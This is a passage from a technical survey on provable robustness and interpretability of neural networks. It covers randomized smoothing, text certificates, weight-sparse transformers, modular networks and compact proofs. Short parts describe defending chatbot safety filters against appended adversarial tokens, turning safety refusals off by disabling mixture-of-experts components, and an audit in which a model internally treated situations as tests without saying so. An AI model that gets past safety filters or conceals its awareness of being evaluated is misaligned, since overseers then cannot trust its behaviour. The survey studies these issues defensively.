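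### Adding noise inside the network

PixelDP (2019) produced the first certificates for ImageNet, using ideas from differential privacy. Differential privacy protects databases by adding enough noise that changing one person's record hardly alters the distribution of published results. PixelDP treats a small change to an image like a change to a record. It can add noise after the first layer instead of to the image, provided that layer has bounded sensitivity. Its certificates were looser than those of Cohen and colleagues. At a radius of 0.5, PixelDP had 16% certified accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 49% for theirs.

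Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied PixelDP to transformers in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*. They added the noise before attention, right after the linear layer that turns image patches into tokens, because attention has no fixed sensitivity. When they added it after an attention block, accuracy stayed the same at every noise level. The network had learned to make its signals so large that the noise had little effect, and adding it therefore did not guarantee robustness.

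PixelDP's version with Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise, failed for a different reason. Its sensitivity limit shrank the first layer's signal to about 4% of the noise, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Instead, limiting the layer's spectral norm restored training but invalidated the original proof. Converting between the norms would have required roughly 100 times as much noise, which Yan and colleagues avoided with a direct proof that does not depend on the number of values. Laplace noise still has to be 1.47 times as large as Gaussian noise for the same privacy guarantee, so they recommend Gaussian noise for ℓ2 robustness.

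*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) makes several noisy observations of an image during denoising and uses differential privacy theory to limit how much they reveal in total. On ImageNet, one version had the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared.

### Cheaper certificates

Methods from 2026 reduce the number of runs by weakening the certificate's guarantee or by relying on approximations. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most certificates with a test that approves an answer if the network's score on a single noisy copy of the image exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by computing full certificates for a few hundred unlabelled images. The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attacker has changed the answer, but it provides no proof for any individual image.

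On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the test approves correct answers for 48.5% of images, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. It needs 51 runs instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 only determine the majority answer. The gap widens at a radius of 0.5, to 28.0% against 47.6%. The test can also serve as a first filter, with full certification only for the images it rejects. At 0.14, this combination matches the share approved by full smoothing but takes 829 runs on average.

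In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid running the network on noisy copies of the image. They approximate the network by a linear function near the image, calculate how noise would spread its scores, and draw samples from the resulting distribution. This is up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They describe the result as a formal guarantee and report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing. But their confidence bound accounts only for random error in sampling from the approximate distribution, not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.25 the noise added to an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 97.

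### Certificates for text

Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words, but it can be added to a language model's numerical inputs. For example, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to measurements of network traffic and certifies predictions against small ℓ2 changes in those measurements, using 200 samples.

For text, random deletion can replace Gaussian noise. Suppose a classifier labels many copies of a text, each with 90% of its tokens deleted at random, and gives 95% of the copies the same answer. If an attacker inserts three tokens, the deletion removes all three with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and what remains is then distributed exactly as if the attacker had done nothing. The answer therefore still gets at least 0.729 × 0.95, or 69%, of the votes, and the same calculation guarantees it a majority for up to six insertions.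 The drawback is that the classifier sees only a tenth of the text, and if it saw half, this argument could not certify even one insertion.

*CERT-ED* uses random deletion to certify insertions, deletions and replacements. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested it with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model of about 125 million parameters, on sorting news texts into four topics. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, and the cheap test in its second row covers insertions only:

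| Tokens changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 91.0 | 84.7 | 75.2 | 60.3 | 38.2 | 14.5 |
| Cheap test | 92.0 | 66.3 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 10.3 | 4.5 |

These results are much better than the 38.8% that bounded layers achieved on the same task for one changed character. The comparison is rough, because one changed character can alter several tokens.

Deletion can also protect a chatbot's safety filter without any randomness. Erase-and-check, a method from 2023, covers attacks that append up to k tokens to a harmful prompt. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on every version made by removing up to k tokens from the end, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One version must be the harmful prompt without the added tokens, so the attack fails if the filter flags that version. For k = 20, this takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker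 could insert 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, there would be about 3 × 10²² ways to choose which 20 to remove. The certificate doesn't cover rewording or harmful prompts that the filter misses, and checking more versions raises the risk of blocking harmless prompts.

All these certificates apply to a choice among a few categories. Two long chatbot replies rarely match word for word, so there is usually no majority reply to certify. Someone first has to sort the replies into categories, such as refusals and answers, and the certificate then covers only the category.

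### How much of the cost moves to inference

At small radii, smoothing avoids most of the accuracy loss that constrained layers cause. With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues' system has 82.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet, about 6 points below its classifier without noise and 26 points above the largest LipNeXt network. At σ = 1, the loss is nearly 29 points. Better components have reduced this loss; the 2019 network had only 44% clean accuracy at the same noise level. But noise destroys information that no denoiser can recover, so systems certified at large radii will continue to lose some accuracy.

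The remaining drawback is the extra computation at inference, when the trained network is used. Smoothing falls far short of the standard of equal accuracy at equal compute. With 10,000 runs per certificate, a query that normally costs one cent would cost $100. Unlike the accuracy loss from constrained layers, however, this expense is optional for each input because the original network is unchanged. A developer can use it at full accuracy for ordinary queries and pay for smoothing only where a certificate is worth the price.

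## Networks with almost all weights set to zero

Randomized smoothing certifies a network without anyone having to understand it. Weight-sparse networks, in which nearly all connection weights are exactly zero, are an attempt to make networks understandable. People can trace some of their computations from one neuron to the next. This doesn't yet certify the network, because knowing how it usually reaches an answer doesn't prove that it will do so for every permitted input. A sparse language model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability. Some researchers argued in late 2026 that ordinary networks may be understandable without this sparsity.

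### Training a network with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using each neuron for several concepts. On this view, a dense network approximates a much larger network with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to train such a sparse network directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

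The researchers trained small transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, their program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 would have about 4,200 nonzero weights out of 4.2 million. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The program also sets about three in four activations to zero.

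The networks in this section have almost all their weights set to zero so that each neuron has few enough connections for a person to follow. Xiao and colleagues also set small weights to zero, but they did so to speed up a verifier.

### Circuits small enough to read

Even a sparse model is too large to read as a whole, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part that performs a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing Python code. In one, the model has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the type determines which operations can follow the variable's name.

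For each task, a search removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. A node is a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes, and removing it means freezing it at its average value over the training data. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights that connect them, called edges, form a circuit.

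Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Performance on the task collapsed when only the circuit was frozen and the rest of the network kept running, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

In the clearest example, a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Near the input, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the sign determines which mark the model writes. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses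 9 of them.

Most of the network is less tidy than this. Gao and colleagues examined three circuits in detail and chose them because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day, partly to remove leftover nodes by hand. They could explain only part of how the network remembers a variable's type.

### A failure predicted from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head attends evenly to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A second head makes the model predict two closing brackets if this average exceeds a threshold.

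The circuit thus measures the share of tokens that are opening brackets, not their number. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model answers both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, so the model will presumably close it with a single bracket, which is wrong.

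Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake on long nested lists. They could also make the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists in the same way, so the sparse model's circuit had revealed a weakness in dense models that nobody had analyzed at the circuit level.

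Ruling out a failure is harder than finding one, though, because a proof about the circuit would not automatically hold for the whole model. The circuit leaves out most of the network, and the omitted parts still run when the model is in use. The six channels in this circuit alone have 283 connections to the rest of the model.

### Why sparse networks cost so much

A network with a thousandth of the usual connections can need more computation than an ordinary one, because the arrangement of its nonzero weights matters more than their number. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units called Tensor Cores, which multiply large blocks of numbers at once. On an H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the other units together. If the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, the chip must either process blocks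 that consist almost entirely of zeros or use the slower units.

Gao and colleagues found that the slower units are the better choice when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. But their training method can't yet take advantage of this, because it calculates an update for every weight, including those at zero, to determine which to keep, and the optimizer stores running averages for all of them. Some chips can skip zeros when two weights in every group of four are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

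Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need wiring that can carry any weight to the right arithmetic unit, and this wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for more arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that networks with irregularly placed zeros can never match dense ones in efficiency and are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

The argument about chips implies that these networks will still need some extra computing power, but not that they must need 100 times as much or more. Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement. For instance, many neurons in their models never become active, which wastes training, and the search for the best connections to keep is inefficient.

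Gao and colleagues have also not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's total, while keeping the circuits readable. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improves its predictions and simplifies its circuits. Adding nonzero weights improves predictions but makes circuits larger, as training on more text generally does. The researchers hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, because studying them might show what to look for in frontier models. OpenAI writes in a plain-language account, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that there is no guarantee the approach will extend to more capable systems.

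Restricting activations instead of weights may reduce efficiency less. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward block can be active for any token. They asked a language model to describe 100 of these neurons and then predict, from the descriptions alone, when each would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model had eight times as many neurons as the dense one. This is a much smaller loss of efficiency than with sparse weights, but the model is tiny and its neurons' connections remain dense.

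### Applying sparse circuits to dense models

Dense models are much more efficient to run than sparse ones, so researchers would like to use sparse circuits to explain them. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt using bridges, which convert a dense model's activations into those of a sparse model at the same layer, and back again. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a computation can start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same result.

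Gao and colleagues tested a bridge between a sparse model and a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that records the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single", and transferred the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Bridges still require training a sparse model, so they suggest using them only for narrow but important subjects, such as deception.

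A 2026 method avoids the second model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each value that passes from A to B depends on only a few inputs and affects only a few outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. When its replacement imitated the original as well as those of rival methods did, this method needed less than 1% of the data they used, and its circuits usually had fewer edges. It worked for a single matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices at once only in the smallest GPT-2, where accumulated errors forced them to retrain the nonzero values.

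### How much people can explain

Even when a circuit for one task is readable, its weights may also do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the role of a single weight can be described across all the text a model handles. Their program sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as near verbs of speech.

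To test a rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies. This must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else must undo at most 25%. The rule also may not apply to more than half of all tokens. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, across ten new texts |
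|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

In their summary, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have a single short description. The strictest test gives lower figures but shows a clearer advantage over dense models. It still leaves at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models unexplained, and a rule that passes the test describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

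Gao and colleagues also question whether their circuits are faithful, meaning that they show how the network really computes its answer. Freezing the other nodes at their averages removes their fluctuations, and a circuit might work only because this interference is gone. The circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which gives the supposedly irrelevant nodes values that they take on other text and swaps values within the circuit that supposedly mean the same thing.

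Gao and colleagues think that freezing nodes is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, since unnatural values should usually hurt performance. That is a reasonable defence of results averaged over many examples, but a safety guarantee would also have to cover rare cases, where an omitted part of the network could change the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

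### Whether dense networks need the constraint

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that dense networks are less tangled than researchers thought. If so, the case for sparse training is weaker. A famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cats and cars, which looked like superposition. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both.

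Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion parameters. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count.

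Researchers often analyse dense models with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computations just as sparsely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" for two inputs that have little else in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

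Not everyone accepts the broader conclusion. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Larger models may also be harder for people to understand. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons for each token in the parts of a Qwen model they tested, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same level. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grew about 20-fold. An explanation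 of a single prediction would therefore have to cover many more neurons in the larger model.

A network's connections can be hard to read even when its neurons are readable. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) rewrote a one-layer model of 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output token favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect hardly changed the model's predictions, but the helpful connections still outnumbered the original model's parameters.

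This may be why Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could reliably explain so few weights in dense models, although their dense models were also far smaller than Cammarata's. Sparse training still has an advantage for tracing every step of a computation, but it may not be worth its drawbacks just to learn what a neuron responds to.

The largest developers have meanwhile moved away from trying to explain whole networks. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could help solve directly. Lindsey (2026) gave a similar account for Anthropic on December 3, 2026, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve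 more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less and monitoring their activations becomes more urgent. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate actual misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems.

Some tools for this work translate a dense model's activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention it. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true.

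## Modular networks and proofs built from understood parts

Engineers verify large systems by dividing them into parts, proving something about each part and combining the results. This works well when the parts affect one another in only a few simple ways. Researchers have trained small neural networks to separate into modules with little loss of accuracy, but there is not much evidence that this makes proofs easier. They have also turned explanations of how networks work into proofs of their accuracy, though only for tiny networks. The main difficulty in both cases is describing what passes between the parts.

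### Proving modules one at a time

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes assume–guarantee reasoning for systems in which one module, A, feeds another, B. One proof shows that A's output always stays within some set S, and another shows that B meets the specification for every input in S. Together, the two proofs show that the whole system meets the specification.

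This can save a great deal of work. If each module has 20 unstable neurons, a verifier that treats A and B as one network may have to check up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) on/off patterns, compared with up to about a million for each module separately. The hard part is finding a suitable S.

For example, let A take two inputs between −1 and 1 and output

u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and u₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2

Module B then outputs u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂, which equal x₁ and x₂, so the specification "no output exceeds 1.5" is true. The exact range of both u₁ and u₂ is [−1, 1], so the obvious choice for S is the box of all combinations of these values. But this box includes u₁ = u₂ = 1, which A can never produce. B would turn that into an output of 2, so the proof fails even though the bounds on u₁ and u₂ are exact.

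The error grows with each added interface. If ten copies of this pair run one after another, the outputs still lie between −1 and 1, but the computed bound doubles with each pair and reaches 1,024.

Choosing |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1 as S solves the problem, because every output of A satisfies this condition and it implies that B's outputs stay between −1 and 1. However, someone has to find such a condition, which is hard in a real network, where thousands of numbers may pass between two layers. It is much easier when only one number passes between modules, because a continuous module turns a box of inputs into a single interval of outputs, which its two endpoints describe exactly.

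*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) splits networks in two because its solvers can handle only a limited number of variables. It uses IBP or CROWN to put a box around the first part's outputs, then searches for violations only in the second part. The proofs are valid, but the box can prevent the method from proving that a robust network is robust.

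### Training networks to separate

Ordinary training does not produce clearly separate modules. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the neurons of a layer into groups and measured clusterability, the share of the sum of squared weights that comes from connections within groups. When they split a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 into two groups, clusterability was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split.

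They then trained networks with this loss, where λ was usually 40:

loss = cross-entropy loss − λ × clusterability

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) used a different penalty in *Seeing is Believing*. They gave every neuron a position in space and penalized long connections more than short ones. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended this idea to reinforcement learning.

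Golechha and colleagues report no loss of overall performance on the tasks they studied. In their CIFAR-10 network with four modules, one module was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer. The circuits for individual categories in an ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the modular network. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (which works like adding hours on a clock) with every component completely separated. In the smallest GPT-2, they separated only the feed-forward matrices. About 1% of the test samples then needed all four modules for a correct prediction, compared with about 30% in a model without this training.

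*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) reports more exact figures for a method that acts on activations instead of weights. Its modular image networks averaged 83.7% accuracy, against 83.9% for ordinary ones, and took 33% longer to train. An earlier method averaged 63.0% and took 79% longer. Modularity can thus reduce accuracy much less than certified training does.

These experiments measured accuracy and circuit size, though, not verification time. Even at a clusterability of 0.99, modules can still be substantially connected. In a layer with four equal modules, three-quarters of the possible connections run between modules. If all of these connections share one strength and all those within modules share another, the total absolute weight between modules is about 17% of the total within them. Interval arithmetic adds up absolute weights, so a good deal of uncertainty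 would still spread from module to module.

Complete separation may not be enough either if the modules share an input. The two neurons in the earlier example, 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), are not connected to each other, but bounding them separately gave a lower bound of −0.5, while the true minimum is 0.5.

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) cites other work in which verifying extracted subnetworks separately helped verification scale. Its own test checks whether a divided network still behaves like the original near its decision boundaries, but does not certify every input in a region.

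### Why mixture-of-experts models are not easier to verify

Some modular networks already compete with the most capable AI systems. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a transformer's feed-forward block with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. This adds parameters without adding computation per token, as Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) explain in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model when it came out in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

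The experts interact because residual connections carry their outputs to all later layers and attention mixes them across tokens. The router also makes verification harder because it selects the experts with the highest scores. When two scores are almost tied, a tiny change in the input can switch experts and make the output jump, and a function with such jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

A verifier would also have to consider every selection of experts that a permitted input could trigger, and there are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 256 in a single layer. The verifier could leave out an expert if it proved that no permitted input reaches that expert, just as it can leave out a neuron that is always off. But that proof would require tight bounds on the router's scores, and therefore on all the layers before the router.

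Researchers disagree about how much experts specialize. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that a single expert typically processes several unrelated kinds of token, and *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that is active whatever the subject. But *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models do. These findings are compatible, since an expert can have many roles even if its neurons have clear ones.

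Specialization can be useful without proofs. *RouterInterp* cites work in which disabling a small set of experts reliably switched safety refusals on or off. Such experiments help people find where a behaviour comes from, but they don't bound what the other experts might do with an unusual prompt.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of how a network works to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no feed-forward block and about 8,000 parameters. The transformers' average accuracy is 99.92%.

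The attention head gives larger numbers much more weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers and the direct path (the residual connection around the head) have little effect.

Each proof has two parts. A program computes a lower bound on accuracy from the network's weights, and a written argument establishes that this bound is valid for any weights. The number of arithmetic operations the program needs serves as the length of the proof. The table gives averages for the 151 networks:

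| Method | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, without separating averages from deviations | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Bound parts separately and approximate the direct path | about 2²¹ | 63.3% |
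| Same, with a cruder bound on the approximation error | about 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

These bounds cover all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, whereas most certificates cover only small changes to a single input. Gross told Filan (2025) in the podcast episode *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that running the network on every possible input takes about a minute. But each extra number in the list multiplies the computation by 64, and a list of 20 numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

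The method in the table's second row avoids most of that work because attention computes a weighted average. To prove that the network answers 9, 3, 7, 5 correctly, it is enough to check simpler inputs such as 9, 3, 3, 5 and 9, 7, 7, 5. If the correct answer scores highest on all of these, it also scores highest on their mixture. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than 5 points.

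Shorter proofs bound parts of the network separately, so the same number can take different values in different parts of the calculation. The box between modules A and B causes the same error. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by splitting some parts into an average, which they kept exact, and a small deviation, for which they assumed the worst case. Without this step, the bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

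A more accurate explanation also gave a better proof. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the numbers, and their bounds were tighter for networks where that was closer to true.

### The unexplained remainder

A proof has to account for the small effects that an explanation leaves out because they seem to do nothing. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1, but if nobody can prove anything about the signs, the proof must allow for a total of 1. In the extreme case in the last row of the table, the direct path has almost no influence on the network's answers, yet a crude bound on its unexplained part makes the whole proof fail.

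These worst-case assumptions also compound when matrices are multiplied. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, which a simple formula approximates very well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined as badly as possible, the error bound became orders of magnitude too large and they could prove nothing useful. They avoided this by working with the product itself, which takes more computation.

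Gross told Filan that fine-tuning networks might suppress such noise. A harder problem is interference from circuits that are useless for one task but needed for another, since training cannot simply remove them. Gross had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to proofs for larger networks. But because proofs are so hard to get, the project had become mainly a way to measure how good an explanation is.

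The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable. It argues that a lack of structure is very hard to prove, even in mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, although there is no reason to expect otherwise. ARC therefore wants to estimate a network's behaviour by assuming that unexplained effects are random until someone finds a pattern in them. For the network that finds the largest number, this method gave an estimate much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

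A pattern that nobody has noticed could make such an estimate wrong, so it is not a certificate. This matters most for safety if an attacker or the training process has created the pattern. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's plan to build an estimator that stays accurate even in these cases, and to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably low.

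Estimates are hard to get too. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks. ARC could derive the error rate of one 10-parameter network, about 1 in 13,000, from its weights with a few operations. The largest network ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It has not managed to explain a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Gross and colleagues' networks are larger but use a simpler mechanism, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

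### Proofs for more complex networks

Later proofs cover ReLU layers, which the first compact proofs left out. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proves how such a layer helps compute modular addition. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares explanations of networks trained on a more general kind of arithmetic. Its own explanation gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did.

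People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to produce them automatically from a crosscoder, an extra network that describes the activations in all layers with one set of features. If K is a layer's Lipschitz constant, the error of this description obeys

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

If each of 22 layers adds a new error of 0.01, the total error is at most 0.22 when K = 1 and at most about 42,000 when K = 2. The method gave meaningful bounds for single feed-forward layers of a 33-million-parameter story model, but not for the whole model.

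Some of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Penalizing this overlap raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in the description's accuracy. But the penalty changes only the crosscoder, not the story model or its Lipschitz constants.

*BlockCert* uses a similar sum to bound the difference between TinyLlama and a simplified copy. It measures the errors on recorded text and assumes some of the Lipschitz constants, so it doesn't claim a guarantee that covers all inputs. Layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 would stop errors from growing, but language models have so far lost much of their accuracy under bounds that tight.

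*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses existing verifiers to find circuits in image networks that provably agree with the full network throughout a region of inputs. The sparse language-model circuits lack this kind of proof, which requires a verifier that can handle the full network.

### When a boundary between parts shortens a proof

Compositional proofs are most promising when the whole network is one module in a larger system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) proposes using a neural verifier to prove that a network meets a condition, then using separate software to prove that the system is safe with any component that meets it. The second proof does not involve the network's weights. The network's inputs and outputs can be few and have a physical meaning, like the distances and speeds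 in ACAS Xu, so engineers can state useful conditions on them. However, the paper identifies only one earlier attempt to verify such a system this way.

A boundary between two parts of a network shortens a proof only if a short, provable statement covers everything that can cross it and later layers do not magnify the remaining error. Understanding how a part works can provide such a statement, as it did for the attention head that favours larger numbers. Weight clusters and specialized experts mainly help people find the part responsible for a behaviour. To make verification easier too, training would have to simplify what crosses the boundary, for instance by limiting it to a few bounded numbers. So far, modular training methods have mostly rewarded weak or short connections instead.

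## Where the lost accuracy comes from and whether scale removes it

Accurate certifiable classifiers exist in theory whenever the categories are far enough apart, but on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best networks lose about 24 points of accuracy when made robust and another 34 when made provably robust. More data and larger models have narrowed the gap for networks with bounded sensitivity, mostly at small ℓ2 radii. Extra data has not helped interval-trained networks, and their certified accuracy at this ℓ∞ radius has hardly changed in years.

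### The price of robustness and the price of proof

RobustBench publicly ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the ranked networks with ordinary ones. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest certified accuracy, from a SortNet trained on extra images from a diffusion model.

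| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network | 99.50% | – |
| Most robust network under attack | 93.6% | 75.28%, unproved |
| SortNet with generated images | 54.75% | 41.78%, proved |
| AD-CERT, the best ReLU network | 53.69% | 35.84%, proved |

Requiring robustness lowers accuracy from 99.50% to 75.28%, a drop of 24.2 points. Requiring proof lowers it further to 41.78%, a drop of 33.5 points. For ReLU networks, requiring proof lowers accuracy by 39.4 points.

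This division is approximate. A stronger attack could lower the 75.28% figure, which would shift part of the accuracy loss attributed to proof to robustness. The networks also differ in size and design, so the loss attributed to proof includes the effect of those differences.

A perfect verifier would recover less than one percentage point of the accuracy lost in making a well-tuned MTL-IBP network provably robust. The rest is lost because training for provability lowers the network's actual robustness as well as its accuracy on clean images.

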